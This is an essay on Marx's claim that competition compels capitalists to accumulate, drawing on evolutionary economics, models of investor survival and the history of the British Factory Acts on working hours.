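If competition constrains individual owners, they change their behaviour when the pressure rises, but if it works only by eliminating firms, each owner carries on as before while the mix of firms changes. Alchian imagines that wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will eventually use less labour. By the same reasoning, owners could sincerely deny that competition makes them reinvest, and firms that reinvest could still come to make up most of their trade.

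But elimination has limits that matter for Marx's argument. Alchian insists that a firm needs only some profit to survive, which can be much less than the greatest possible profit. As in a race, the fastest runner wins even if all of them are loafing. If every owner in a trade spends a fifth of his profits on himself, none of them falls behind by doing so until one spends less and uses the money to cut his costs. Long survival is also weak evidence that a firm has done anything right. Alchian borrows a calculation from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, until the player who won the first toss is level with his opponent again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

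Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a similar theory of industry in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow established decision rules and search for better ones, and the most profitable tend to drive the others out of business by reinvesting their profits. According to Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Nelson and Winter showed that the firms with the highest profits build up retained earnings fastest and come to dominate, provided that prices stay fixed and all firms have access to the same technology. This result shows which methods win among firms that grow out of their earnings, but not that an owner has to retain his earnings, since the model assumes that firms grow in this way.

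Even which methods win becomes uncertain once prices can change. Suppose steam mills are more profitable than water mills while there are few steam mills. As steam mills expand, they may push up the price of coal, and the water mills will recover. Blume and Easley proved in earlier work that this kind of feedback can keep an industry from ever reaching a stable state, and that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that natural selection justifies treating firms as if they maximised profits. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that his first models, in the early 1960s, showed that this conclusion depends on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

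### A hundred years of saving and spending

An owner who saves less than an equally profitable rival accumulates capital more slowly. Suppose two owners, Ash and Birch, each start with £10,000 and earn 5% a year. Ash reinvests all his profit, while Birch consumes a fifth of his, so Ash's capital grows by 5% a year and Birch's by 4%.

| | Ash's capital | Birch's capital | Ash's share of the total |
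|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | £10,000 | £10,000 | 50% |
| **After 25 years** | £33,900 | £26,700 | 56% |
| **After 50 years** | £114,700 | £71,100 | 62% |
| **After 100 years** | £1,315,000 | £505,000 | 72% |

Ash would own 99% of their joint capital after about 480 years. But after the first century Birch's capital has grown about fiftyfold, and he spends £5,050 a year on himself instead of £100. An owner who consumed his entire profit would by then still have £10,000 and an income of £500, though this would be less than 1% of the capital he and Ash held together. As long as everyone earns 5% whatever the size of his capital, an owner who saves less has a smaller share of the total but is not ruined.

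Marx's argument requires larger capitals to earn higher rates of profit. Suppose Ash earns 5%, and Birch's rate is one percentage point lower for every 10% by which his capital falls short of Ash's. In the first year Birch earns as much as Ash but saves a little less. The next year his capital is slightly smaller than Ash's, so he earns a slightly lower rate and falls further behind. After 28 years his capital has almost doubled, to £19,000, but it is less than half of Ash's, and he starts to make a loss. He has failed to preserve his capital even though he extended it every year. Greater thrift would only have delayed the losses. If he had consumed a twentieth of his profit instead of a fifth, they would have started after about forty years.

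The outcome depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If each 10% shortfall lowers Birch's rate of profit by only a fifth of a percentage point, the rate can never fall below 3%, and he stays in business however far ahead Ash gets. Results vary just as much with a minimum size. If a firm in their trade needs at least four fifths of the largest firm's capital to be viable, Birch drops out in the 24th year, and if it needs only half, he lasts until the 73rd. If the minimum rises by less than 4% a year, he never drops out. Marx's premises can therefore produce compulsion, but he gives no figures for how much size matters, and that surely differs from trade to trade.

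How a family passes on its capital can also matter more than how much it saves. If Ash's family divides its capital equally between two heirs every 25 years, three divisions leave eight owners by the end of the century with about £164,000 each. If Birch's firm passes each time to a single heir, Birch's family ends up with the largest firm even though it spent more.

Uncertain profits give an owner another reason to retain his earnings, one that does not depend on size. Blume and Easley report a result by the economists Dutta and Radner about owners who decide each year how much to withdraw from a firm. If later dividends count for less than earlier ones, the policy worth most to the owners limits how much they leave in the firm, so a long enough run of losses can always bankrupt it. Suppose an owner with £10,000 is equally likely to gain £3,000 or lose £2,000 each year, an average gain of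 5%, and withdraws whatever he has above £10,000. Five bad years in a row will ruin him, and such a run takes 62 years on average to occur. If he instead kept his gains in reserve and went on trading on the same scale, his chance of ever going bankrupt would be less than one in five.

This supports Marx's view that an owner must add to his capital to keep it. However, it explains why he would hold a reserve, which could sit in a bank or in government bonds, and not why he would build a second mill. It would also apply equally to a monopolist with unsteady sales.

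### Which investors survive

Economists have studied the same question for financial assets, where the rate of return does not depend on the size of the holding. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that, among traders with fixed habits of saving and investing, a trader eventually owns everything if he is the only one who both saves at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else and spreads his investments according to the true probabilities of the possible outcomes. As with Alchian's travellers, the result does not depend on his reasons for acting this way.

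*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) models investors who choose how much to save based on their preferences and beliefs. A discount factor measures each investor's patience. An investor with a factor of 0.96 values a benefit a year from now at 96% of the same benefit today. The paper assumes complete markets, meaning that people can trade in advance on every possible turn of events. Under that assumption, only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine who survives, and their attitudes to risk make no difference.

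The simplest version, in which the same probabilities apply every year and nobody learns, appears in Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*. Each investor has a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs.

The error is the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log(p ÷ q), where p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the probability the investor gives it. It is zero if he gives every outcome its true probability. If an investor's index is lower than somebody else's, his consumption falls towards zero.

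Patience can only partly make up for mistakes. Suppose an investor with a discount factor of 0.96 believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. His error is about 0.020 and his index is −0.061. A less patient investor, with a discount factor of 0.95, knows the coin is fair and has an index of −0.051, so he survives and the more patient one vanishes. If both knew the coin was fair, the more patient one would survive instead.

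This looks much harsher than the case of Birch, who saved less and grew rich, because Blume and Easley cap the total amount of goods in the economy. Under that cap, an investor whose share shrinks towards nothing must end up with nothing, whereas in a growing economy a shrinking share can still be a growing sum, as Birch's was. Blume and Easley note that their conclusions still hold if the total grows slowly enough but may fail if it grows too fast. For an economy that expands as Marx expected capitalism to, the theorem is a safer guide to who will hold most of the wealth than to who will be ruined.

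Nobody forces an impatient investor out of the market. He sells claims on his later income because he would rather have the money now, and he considers himself better off after each sale. Wealth ends up with patient people, although nobody has had to become more patient. Similarly, if some owners of firms in a trade gradually and willingly spend their capital, those who reinvest may be the only ones left. That would explain why most capitalists behave as Marx described, but it would not show that competition compelled any of them.

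The results also change when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. Blume and Easley explain that over-optimistic investors may bid asset prices so high that a sensible investor prefers to consume more now and save less. His decision is correct given the price, but he fails to survive because the optimists keep saving. If this happens among owners of firms, those who come to dominate may be the ones who overrated the returns to expansion. Unequal access to markets need not have this effect, however. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) studied investors who can each trade only some of the available assets, and found that all of them survive if their beliefs are correct, they are equally patient, and their opportunities are nested, meaning that of any two investors, one can make every distinction between future events that the other can.

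### The capitalist who wants to enjoy his money

Marx did not think that real capitalists save everything they can. He uses John Aikin's 1795 account of trade in Manchester to show how their habits changed. The first manufacturers there lived like misers because profits were low and they could expand only by being extremely frugal. Early in the eighteenth century, neighbours shook their heads at a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine, and a manufacturer spent sixpence on punch and a penny on tobacco in an evening at the public house. No one actually engaged in business kept his own carriage until 1758. By the end of the century, luxury was common.

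Marx writes that the mature capitalist, like Goethe's Faust, is torn between two desires, one to accumulate wealth and the other to enjoy it. Around 1820, the English economist Thomas Malthus proposed to settle this conflict by having manufacturers save while landlords, officials and the clergy spent. The manufacturers had long been living well themselves, and they objected loudly.

Marx adds that luxury can become a business necessity, since an owner who displays his wealth gets credit more easily. Suppose Birch's £100 a year goes on a carriage and good dinners, and these persuade a bank to lend him £10,000 at 4% instead of 5%. The £100 he saves in interest each year covers the spending, so he can expand as fast as Ash. But almost any spending could be called a business expense on this reasoning, and then no amount of luxury would count as evidence against the claim that competition forces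 owners to accumulate. To keep the claim testable, one would have to ask whether an owner who gave up his carriage would lose credit or customers.

Even without this effect, Marx holds that an owner's spending can rise along with his accumulation. Unlike a miser, who grows rich by living on little, a capitalist grows rich according to how much labour he can extract from others. Marx grants that in any one year a pound spent is a pound not invested, but over the years both amounts can increase, as they do for Birch. In one example, he supposes that capitalists reinvest 80% of their surplus value and consume 20%, the same proportions as Birch, so that £2,400 out of £3,000 becomes new capital. An owner can safely keep to these proportions as long as his rivals do the same, but he comes under pressure to live more modestly when one of them spends less and uses the money to undercut him.

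## What Marx means by calling capitalists personifications of capital

In chapter 10, on the working day, Marx says that as a capitalist, an owner is only capital personified, and that his soul is the soul of capital. The words "as a capitalist" limit this claim to one side of the man's life. The claim is therefore compatible with chapter 24, where Marx writes that as wealth grows, the capitalist "ceases to be the mere incarnation of capital". In Marx's terms, an owner who has learned to enjoy his money is no longer purely a capitalist. Most of the passages in which Marx uses the idea of personification contain a similar limit, and readers disagree about how much Marx concedes by it.

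### The main passages

Marx comes closest to a definition in chapter 4, just after the formula M–C–M′, in which an owner lays out money and gets back more. The owner makes this increase his personal aim. Marx says that he functions as a capitalist, as capital "personified and endowed with consciousness and a will", only in so far as gaining ever more wealth is the sole motive of his operations. Marx calls him a rational miser because he keeps putting his money back into trade instead of hoarding it. Marx does not say here how often real owners act from this motive alone.

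In Chapter 10, Marx applies the idea to working hours. An employer has bought a day's labour power and wants as much work from it as he can get. Marx imagines a worker replying that if long hours wear him out in ten years, when he could have worked for thirty at a reasonable pace, he gives up three days' labour power for each day's pay. The worker demands normal hours without appealing to the employer's kindness. The employer may be a model citizen and belong to a society for preventing cruelty to animals, he says, but "the thing that you represent face to face with me has no heart". Marx also applies the idea to workers. Factories called those who worked the whole day "full-timers" and children under 13 "half-timers", and he comments that the worker is here nothing more than personified labour-time.

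Marx explains in "Results of the Immediate Process of Production", a draft chapter that he left out of *Capital*, that employers' power comes from what they own. He writes in *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864* that a chair with a velvet cover can serve as a throne but is not a throne by nature. Similarly, cotton and spindles are capital only where the people who work with them own none and have to sell their labour power to someone who does. He calls the buyer "only the personification of objectified labour", meaning the products of past work, and says that the means of subsistence buy the worker instead of the other way round. People who own the food and tools can set the conditions on which everyone else works, whatever the owners' characters. The psychoanalyst Andreas Peglau, in *People as puppets*, quotes another passage from the draft, in which Marx describes the capitalist's rule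 over the worker as the rule of the thing over the human being.

In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx says that he does not paint capitalists and landlords in rosy colours, but also that he deals with individuals only in so far as they personify economic categories. He views economic development as a process of natural history, and adds that this standpoint "can less than any other make the individual responsible" for relations that he remains a product of, however far he may rise above them in his own mind.

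### Bearers and character masks

In German, the preface also calls individuals the *Träger*, or bearers, of class relations and interests. Kyle Baasch (2020), in *The theatre of economic categories*, points out that the verb *tragen* can mean to carry or wear, and also to hold up. If capitalists bear their role as a person wears a coat, there is more to them than the role, but if they bear it as a beam holds up a roof, they are part of the structure and nothing else about them matters to the theory. The French translation of 1872, which Marx oversaw, uses *supports* in the preface, and the French philosopher Louis Althusser later took the word in this structural sense. The English translators of 1887 wrote "embodiments", which loses the distinction.

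Baasch draws on chapter 2 of Marx's *Capital* to argue that there is a person behind the mask. The German text speaks of people's economic character masks (*Charaktermasken*) and says that they confront one another as bearers of economic relations. Baasch infers that people who wear masks are not identical with them. The 1887 translation instead makes buyers and sellers characters on a stage who merely personify their economic relations with one another. This keeps the theatrical image but omits the mask and the bearer, and so loses the suggestion that there is somebody underneath. Falko Schmieder, in *Charaktermaske*, finds the compound odd even in German because its two nouns conflict, and thinks Marx exploited the tension. We usually think of character as a person's own and of a mask as something that hides it, but here the character comes with the mask.

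Baasch also cites Marx's remark that capitalists and the writers who defend them cannot think of the means of production apart from the masks those means wear today, just as a slave-owner cannot think of a worker as anything but a slave. This is good evidence for Baasch's reading, since Marx treats confusing the wearer with the mask as a mistake that others make. It does not settle how much difference the wearer makes, because a man who would lose his living by taking off the mask may act as it requires all day long.

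### Five claims in one word

When Marx calls capitalists personifications of capital, he could be making any of five claims. He could be leaving out everything about people except their economic position, or describing what that position requires of them. He could also mean that capitalists want nothing but gain, that anyone else in their place would do the same, or that they are not to blame for what they do. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

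The preface mostly supports reading personification as a method. Marx says there that a student of economic forms has no microscope or chemical reagents and must use abstraction instead. *Vampires, Foetuses and Ventriloquism* takes "the capitalist" this way, as an abstract type that makes it easier to discuss how capital works. One judges a method by its results. In the chapter 12 example, an observer who knows nothing about the owners except their costs can work out that the price will fall from 1s to 9d, so the analysis loses nothing by leaving out their personalities.

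Peglau's title accuses Marx and Engels of suppressing the real psyche. If personification is only a first step in the analysis, the missing psychology can be added later. Michael Williams (1996), in *Translator's lot is not a happy one*, describes the character mask as the most abstract view of people. At the next stage, he and Geert Reuten add competing individuals with free will. This answers Peglau only if someone carries out the later stages, as Marx might have done in his unwritten treatise on competition.

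As a description of a role, personification means that certain tasks and standards go with being a capitalist. He advances money, hires workers, sells what they make and has to end up with more than he laid out. Standards that apply to owners regardless of their character would support this claim. Marx mentions one in chapter 24, where double-entry bookkeeping counts an owner's private spending against his capital. The bookkeeper records the owner's dinners as money taken out of the business, however much or little he eats.

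### Engels and the motives of capitalists

The claim that capitalists want nothing but gain needs evidence of what they do when profit conflicts with something else they care about. Chapter 4 cannot provide it, because it makes the motive part of the definition of a capitalist. An owner with other aims would not be a counterexample, because he would not count as capital personified while he pursued them.

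Engels was a partner in his father's cotton firm for years. In a letter that Peglau quotes, he refuses to apologise for this and says he would go to the stock exchange at once if he were sure of making a million there for the party. Peglau notes that Engels looked after the business with unexpected zeal and was sometimes forced to dismiss employees, but concludes that Engels was a character mask only to a limited extent.

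If Engels wanted the money for a revolution, he hardly meets the condition in chapter 4. But he still bought his employees' labour power and could dismiss them, and a worker he dismissed lost the same wages as one dismissed by a miser. An owner can therefore perform the role without the motive Marx attaches to it. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that an owner usually needs his firm to make a profit before he can get what he wants from it, whether that is a carriage or a workers' party. On this view he need not be greedy, but he also need not accumulate endlessly, since a man who wants money for a purpose can stop when he has enough.

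### Owen and the claim that anyone would do the same

We can test whether anyone else in a capitalist's place would do the same by comparing different people in the same position, ideally at the head of the same firm. Economists have since done this with chief executives. The cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland allow a rougher comparison from Marx's century. The Welsh manufacturer Robert Owen and his partners bought the mills from Owen's father-in-law, David Dale, for £60,000, and Owen took charge on 1 January 1800.

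Owen at first acted much as one would expect from Marx's theory. According to Undiscovered Scotland, he lengthened the working day from 13 to 14 hours and dismissed anyone found drunk three times, and the workers thought him a harsh outsider. New Lanark's *Introducing Robert Owen* credits him with later ending the employment of orphans, keeping children under ten out of the mills, opening a nursery and schools, and shortening the day to 10½ hours, all paid for out of profits. Grace's Guide instead reports a cut from 11¾ hours to 10¾ in 1816.

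The business grew under Owen. New Lanark's account puts the value of the mills at £114,000 in 1813, a rise of about 4.7% a year since 1799, and Barricades' *Robert Owen and New Lanark* reports that profits had nearly doubled by 1818. These figures are weak evidence of how shorter hours affected profits, because the valuation came three years before the 1816 cut in hours, the profit figure came only two years after it, and wartime inflation probably accounts for some of the growth. But they do show that an unusual owner could stay in business in a competitive trade for nearly two decades.

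This is a problem for the claim that owners are interchangeable. Dale's mills had employed orphans, and Owen stopped the practice at the same mills in the same trade. Both men, however, kept their workers on full pay when production was disrupted, Dale when his first mill burned down in 1788 and Owen when a trade dispute with the United States cut off his cotton in 1806. Owen was also an exceptional case. Other mill-owners may have tried similar reforms and gone bankrupt without becoming famous.

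Marx's method can work even if owners are not interchangeable. In chapter 12, the innovator earns 3s a day, while his rivals earned 1s before he undercut them. He could spend 2s a day on a school and still be as well off as they had been. An observer who knew only the firms' costs would predict his method and his price correctly, but could not predict the school. Similarly, an actuary who knows only his clients' ages can estimate how many will die this year, though two clients of sixty may differ greatly in health. Marx can ignore the differences between mill-owners when he explains why yarn gets cheaper, even though it mattered a great deal to an orphan at New Lanark whether Dale or Owen owned the mill.

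Owen's freedom depended on his co-owners as well as his competitors. Grace's Guide says that his partners remained suspicious of him despite his success. In 1813 he outbid them for the mills at auction and formed a new partnership with several Quakers and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, among others. He could not have bought the mills alone, so he needed investors who would tolerate his plans.

### When managers run the firm

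Owen both part-owned and managed his mills. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx considers what happens when the people who own capital are not the ones who put it to work. Chapter 23 starts with a capitalist who works with borrowed money. He pays the lender part of his profit as interest and keeps the rest, which Marx calls profit of enterprise. The economist J. W. Mason remarks that the capitalist of the first volume is simply the personification of capital, but that it is no longer obvious who the capitalist is once loans and salaried managers come in.

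The separation goes further in the joint-stock company, which Marx discusses in chapter 27 of *Capital Vol. III Part V*. The manager administers other people's capital, and his salary is, or should be, the price of a kind of skilled labour. The shareholders receive the entire profit merely for owning the firm. Engels later added the example of the United Alkali Trust, which had combined more than thirty British chemical works. The former owners received shares, and the same people as before kept managing the technical side of each works, while a central management took over the business decisions.

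All this fits the view of personification as a role, since a capitalist's tasks can pass to a salaried employee. But Marx thinks it matters who performs them. People who use capital they do not own "tackle things quite differently than the owner", who anxiously weighs how much of his own money he can risk. Marx blames overproduction and reckless speculation partly on this difference. He also notes that a joint-stock company can keep operating with a profit no higher than ordinary interest.

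Someone who thinks capitalists are interchangeable could reply that owners and managers act differently because they are in different positions. This is fair, but it weakens the claim. One could also say that Owen was in a different position with his Quaker partners than with his earlier ones. If every difference in conduct counts as a difference in position, the claim that anyone in the same position would do the same can never turn out false.

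Marx gives another example in the same chapter, co-operative factories owned by their workers. He writes that the workers had become their own capitalist. The conflict between capital and labour disappeared inside the factory, but the factories were bound to reproduce the shortcomings of the surrounding system. The workers could decide who gave orders in the workshop, but they still had to sell their goods in competition with everyone else.

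### Are capitalists to blame?

The preface seems to excuse capitalists. If they merely bear social relations that they did not create, a manufacturer who makes children work for fourteen hours can say that the market forced him to, and that anyone else would have done the same. Critics can fairly object that the theory, hostile as it is to capitalism, then leaves nobody responsible for what happens under it.

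Marx says only that the individual is not responsible for economic relations such as wage labour. No mill-owner invented wage labour, and none could abolish it by closing his mill. He may still be responsible for how he runs the mill, just as a judge who did not write a harsh penal code may still be at fault if he takes bribes or always chooses the heaviest sentence the code allows.

Marx himself repeats harsh judgements of individual capitalists. In chapter 10 he quotes factory inspectors on the "fraudulent mill-owner", who starts work a quarter of an hour early, finishes late and trims the mealtimes. This adds up to 5 hours 40 minutes of illegal work a week, or 27 working days a year. In their report on the slump of 1857–58, when 122 mills in one district had been given up and 143 stood idle, the inspectors say that bad trade led "unscrupulous men" to break the law for the extra profit.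 They recognised the pressure on these owners and blamed them anyway. Marx also quotes a highly respectable master who argued from gain rather than survival, saying that ten minutes' overtime a day would put £1,000 a year in his pocket.

Even if all owners would have done the same, they could still have done wrong, because they might all have given in to a strong temptation. An owner has a better excuse if every alternative would have ruined him. One who loses a shilling a day with the old method can reasonably say that he had to adopt the new one, but an innovator who clears three shillings cannot say that he had to employ orphans. Economics can help establish what a decent choice would have cost an owner, but how much of that cost he ought to have borne is a moral question that the theory of personification does not settle.

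In his letter, Engels defended making money by pointing to what he could do with it for the party, not by claiming that he was compelled to make it. Someone who accepts this defence can still ask whether he was fair to the people he dismissed.

Blaming an owner, even justly, may also do little for his workers if his successor would keep the same hours. How far this is true depends on how interchangeable owners are, and Owen's workers had reason to be glad they worked for him. The worker in chapter 10 does not rely on finding such an employer. He tells his employer that overwork robs him of two thirds of the value of his labour power, but he demands a working day of normal length whoever the employer is.

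## How law can lift the pressure: the case of working hours

Marx argues in chapter 10 of *Capital* that competition keeps even a kind employer from granting a normal working day on his own, and that workers had to win a law that bound all employers at once.

Marx admits that employers themselves have a reason to want shorter hours. Overwork wears people out early, so somebody has to raise and feed their replacements sooner, just as a machine wears out faster if it runs day and night. But this cost is spread over the whole trade, while the profit from the extra hours goes to the owner who works his people longest. As long as the countryside supplies new hands, he can use up the ones he has and hire others. Marx compares employers to speculators in a share swindle, who all know the crash must come and all hope it will ruin somebody else. He concludes that the outcome does not depend on the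 good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because free competition turns the inherent laws of capitalist production into "external coercive laws" with power over him.

### The Staffordshire potteries and the Blackburn mills

Marx gives two examples in a footnote to this passage. The first is from 1863, when 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, signed a petition asking for a law. They deplored the evils of child labour in their trade but said that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. Parliament soon brought the potteries under the factory laws.

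Marx added the other example to a later edition. When the price of cotton rose, mill-owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten working time for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand their business at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

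The potteries' difficulty resembles one that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1832 when discussing child labour. Everybody may gain if everybody follows a rule, he wrote, yet nobody has an interest in following it without some assurance that others will too. Ertürk (2019), in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*, quotes this remark and treats Marx's employers as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pottery makes £1,000 a year while the whole trade works children for long hours. If the whole trade shortened the children's hours, the pottery would make £1,100, because the next generation of potters would be healthier. The first two rows of the table show what the pottery makes under an agreement without a law. The third assumes a law with a fine of £600 and a one-in-four chance of conviction, which costs an offender £150 a year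 on average.

| | Other potteries shorten hours | Other potteries keep long hours |
|---|---|---|
| **It shortens hours** | £1,100 | £800 |
| **It keeps long hours** | £1,200 | £1,000 |
| **It keeps long hours and risks the fine** | £1,050 | £850 |

Under the agreement, an owner profits more from long hours whatever the others do, but under the law he does best to obey only if he expects the others to obey. Ertürk shows that in such cases the law becomes more or less self-enforcing once enough owners comply, and that a heavier or more certain penalty lowers the number needed. Every owner would ignore the law if the chance of conviction fell to one in ten and obey it if the chance rose to one in two.

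A law also binds firms that never signed an agreement, and it does not expire after a few months. But a nine-hour law would not have solved everything in Blackburn, where the richer firms may have kept to the shorter hours and installed more looms, which the law would still have allowed. The two examples also do not prove that the owners who asked for laws meant well. The Blackburn employers wanted relief from larger rivals, and the Staffordshire firms, which were large themselves, may have expected the law to hurt small potteries more.

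### Why early Factory Acts failed

Parliament passed five laws on factory labour between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them. The Act of 1833, which covered textile mills, was more serious. It banned most work by children under nine, limited those under 13 to eight hours a day and those from 13 to 18 to twelve, and forbade night work for both groups. Adults could work any hours. The eight-hour limit did not apply to twelve-year-olds until March 1836, and silk manufacturers won an exemption by claiming that their works would otherwise have to stop. Marx reports that a later investigation showed this claim was a lie. According to UK Parliament, the Act provided four inspectors for about 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded it.

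Inspectors also had trouble telling when an owner broke the law. The legal factory day ran from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 in the evening, and a child could work his eight hours at any time within it. Parliament expected owners to employ one set of children until the early afternoon and another set after that. Many owners instead sent the same children in and out of the mill throughout the day, with different mealtimes for each. Under this "false relay" system, an inspector who found a boy at work at eight in the evening could not tell how long he had worked that day. The inspector could easily see whether a mill was running late, but not who had worked too long. As an inspector quoted in *Factory bill* put it, "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other".

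Some owners who obeyed the Act complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who did not. They had reason to complain, because when only scrupulous owners obey a law, they are in the same position as a pottery that shortens its hours alone.

An Act of 1844 tried to stop the relays. It required owners to count the hours of all children and young persons in a mill from the moment any of them started work in the morning, and to set their clocks by a public one, such as the railway's. It gave women the same twelve-hour limit as young persons and cut children's hours to six and a half, though it let children work from the age of eight instead of nine. Since men could not run most processes without women and children, in practice their day fell to twelve hours too. An Act of 1847 then reduced the limit for women and young persons to eleven hours, and to ten from May 1848.

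Employers competed in whatever ways the law still allowed. Some dismissed women and young persons and put men on night work. The Act of 1844 regulated children who started after noon less strictly than those who started in the morning, so other employers kept children at work from two o'clock until half past eight without a break. In July 1850, employers at 257 factories were keeping 3,742 children at work into the evening with the men. Many owners also told the inspectors that they would bring back relays for women and young persons.

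Local magistrates let mill owners use relays. In Stockport an inspector had refused to approve a relay plan drawn up by a cotton-spinner named Eskrigge. A few months later Eskrigge's relative came before the town's magistrates for using the same plan. Three of the four magistrates were cotton-spinners, and Eskrigge presided. They acquitted the man, and Eskrigge introduced the plan in his own mill. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, won the magistrates' support in only one, and gave up. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act did not forbid relays. Marx writes that many owners who had been afraid to use relays now took them up eagerly, as one would expect if their obedience had depended on the risk of conviction and on what their rivals did.

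The Act of August 1850 solved the problem of checking hours by shortening the period in which work was legal. Women and young persons could now work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, and all had to take their hour and a half of meal breaks at the same time. An inspector who found a woman at her loom at seven in the evening needed no further evidence of a violation. In return, workers accepted ten and a half hours on weekdays instead of ten, with a shorter Saturday. Parliament extended the six-to-six limit to children in 1853.

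The law also protected workers from competition with one another. Employers had cited men who worked 12 to 15 hours a day as proof that workers wanted long days. When Horner asked these men, most said they would rather work ten hours for less pay, but that others would immediately take their places if they refused the longer hours. Moos (2021), in *The political economy of state regulation*, traces the problem the Acts addressed to the incentives of households as well as firms.

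### Who made the laws pass

Marx calls the normal working day the product of a long civil war between capitalists and workers. He thinks workers won because the propertied classes were divided. In the early 1840s the manufacturers' leaders promised workers a ten-hour day in exchange for their support in repealing the Corn Laws, which kept out cheap foreign grain. Landowners, whose rents depended on high grain prices, attacked conditions in the mills. After losing the Corn Laws in 1846, they took revenge by voting for the ten-hour bill. This partly explains how a state that Marx describes as run by capitalists and landlords could restrain capitalists, a question that later Marxist theorists of the state took up.

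The events of 1848–50 are good evidence for his view. After the defeat of Chartism, the workers' movement for the vote, employers began to defy the Acts openly, although the Acts themselves had not changed. The compromise of 1850 came only after angry mass meetings in Lancashire and Yorkshire. Chartism's defeat may not have been the only cause of the employers' defiance, since better trade after the slump of 1846–47 probably also made long hours more profitable.

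Ertürk also argues that organised workers may be able to punish owners who break the law when the state cannot, and so help employers as a class to a result they could not reach by themselves. He thinks the Acts made both classes better off, because worn-out workers were becoming hard to replace as the supply from the countryside dried up. But in Marx's account, an office in Manchester was still supplying mills with labourers from farming districts in 1834, and agents found the countryside empty only in 1860, ten years after the compromise. If workers were still easy to replace in the 1840s, most owners had little to gain from shorter hours even if all their rivals adopted them, and workers had to force the law on the owners.

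The American economist Howard Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, explained the 1833 Act by competition among manufacturers. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (Jane Takes On History, 2020) summarises his argument that the largest textile firms, which mostly used steam, backed the Act to raise the costs of small water-powered mills. The small mills employed more children and wanted to work longer days to make up time lost to droughts and floods. If they cut their output, cloth prices would rise and the large firms would gain.

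Figures in Clark Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) support part of this. He estimates that in 1835 children made up at least 21% of workers in water-powered mills and about 14% in steam-powered ones. If everyone had been working twelve hours, cutting children's hours to eight would have reduced labour by 7% in the water mills and by just under 5% in the steam mills. The Act therefore hurt both, and a steam mill would have gained only if cloth prices rose enough to cover its own loss.

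Some large firms employed many children. In *Child labour and industrialization*, You and Tertzakian (2025) studied the records of two large, technically advanced cotton businesses. At the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, children under 13 made up 18% of the workforce in 1838 and 22% in 1841, at least twice the national share reported by inspectors. You and Tertzakian suggest that large firms could more easily pay for the schooling the law required and organise children in shifts. If they are right, large mills could still have gained from regulation because they coped with it better, rather than because they had less use for children.

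Marvel's theory also explains less about the later Acts. Manufacturers led the opposition in 1847, and too many of them joined the revolt that followed for it to have been the work of a few backward mills. In *Accounting and social conflict*, Toms and Shepherd (2017) offer a more flexible version of the theory, arguing that mill-owners split over regulation according to their machinery and how they organised work, and that some joined the reformers. These owners supplied figures from their own businesses, which the campaigners used in Parliament to answer other owners' claims that shorter hours would destroy profits. The workers' movement thus had allies among the mill-owners, whose reasons for supporting it came partly from competition.

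Nardinelli argues mainly that the Acts mattered much less than either side supposed. He holds that child labour in textiles was already declining before 1833. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he attributes the decline to new technology, which reduced the demand for children's work, and to rising incomes, which reduced the supply. If he is right, competition itself was getting rid of child labour by rewarding owners who bought better machines.

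His figures, taken from inspectors' reports, show the number of children under 13 in textile factories falling from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. But as he notes, inspectors began to enforce the Act only after the 1835 count, so this fall looks more like an effect of the law than a sign that it was unnecessary. You and Tertzakian doubt that the number fell. They looked up children from the mills' records in the 1851 census, found that it had missed a third of them, and estimate that at least 58,000 children under 13 still worked in textiles that year. The comparison is not exact, because the census recorded occupations, and some of these children may have worked at home. Their records also start in 1838, so they cannot test directly whether child labour was falling before the Act.

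The Acts mainly regulated how long children worked, which neither count measures. An owner who obeyed the law by replacing one set of children on a twelve-hour day with two sets on half-days would have employed twice as many children. Steady numbers at the Strutt mills are therefore compatible with a large cut in each child's hours. A decline in child labour also does not explain why women, and in practice men, came to work ten and a half hours instead of twelve or more.

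### What competition still compelled

English mill-owners had said for decades that competition left them no choice about hours. Within a few years of the 1850 Act, their mills were running shorter hours and prospering. Marx describes the growth of the regulated industries from 1853 to 1860 as wonderful, and says that the same owners who had resisted each step now boasted of the contrast with unregulated trades. Bernice Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, agrees that the inspectors made the law work without the economic ruin its opponents had predicted.

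The owners' earlier claim may still have been true of each of them separately. An unusually profitable owner such as Robert Owen could shorten hours by himself, but one with thin margins would have lost business to rivals who kept their machines running. What the coercive laws of competition force an owner to do depends on what his rivals are free to do. If the law forbids all of them a fourteen-hour day, the pressure to cut costs no longer requires one. That pressure continues in other forms, as the night work and the afternoon shifts for children showed, so each legal limit is likely to need further ones.

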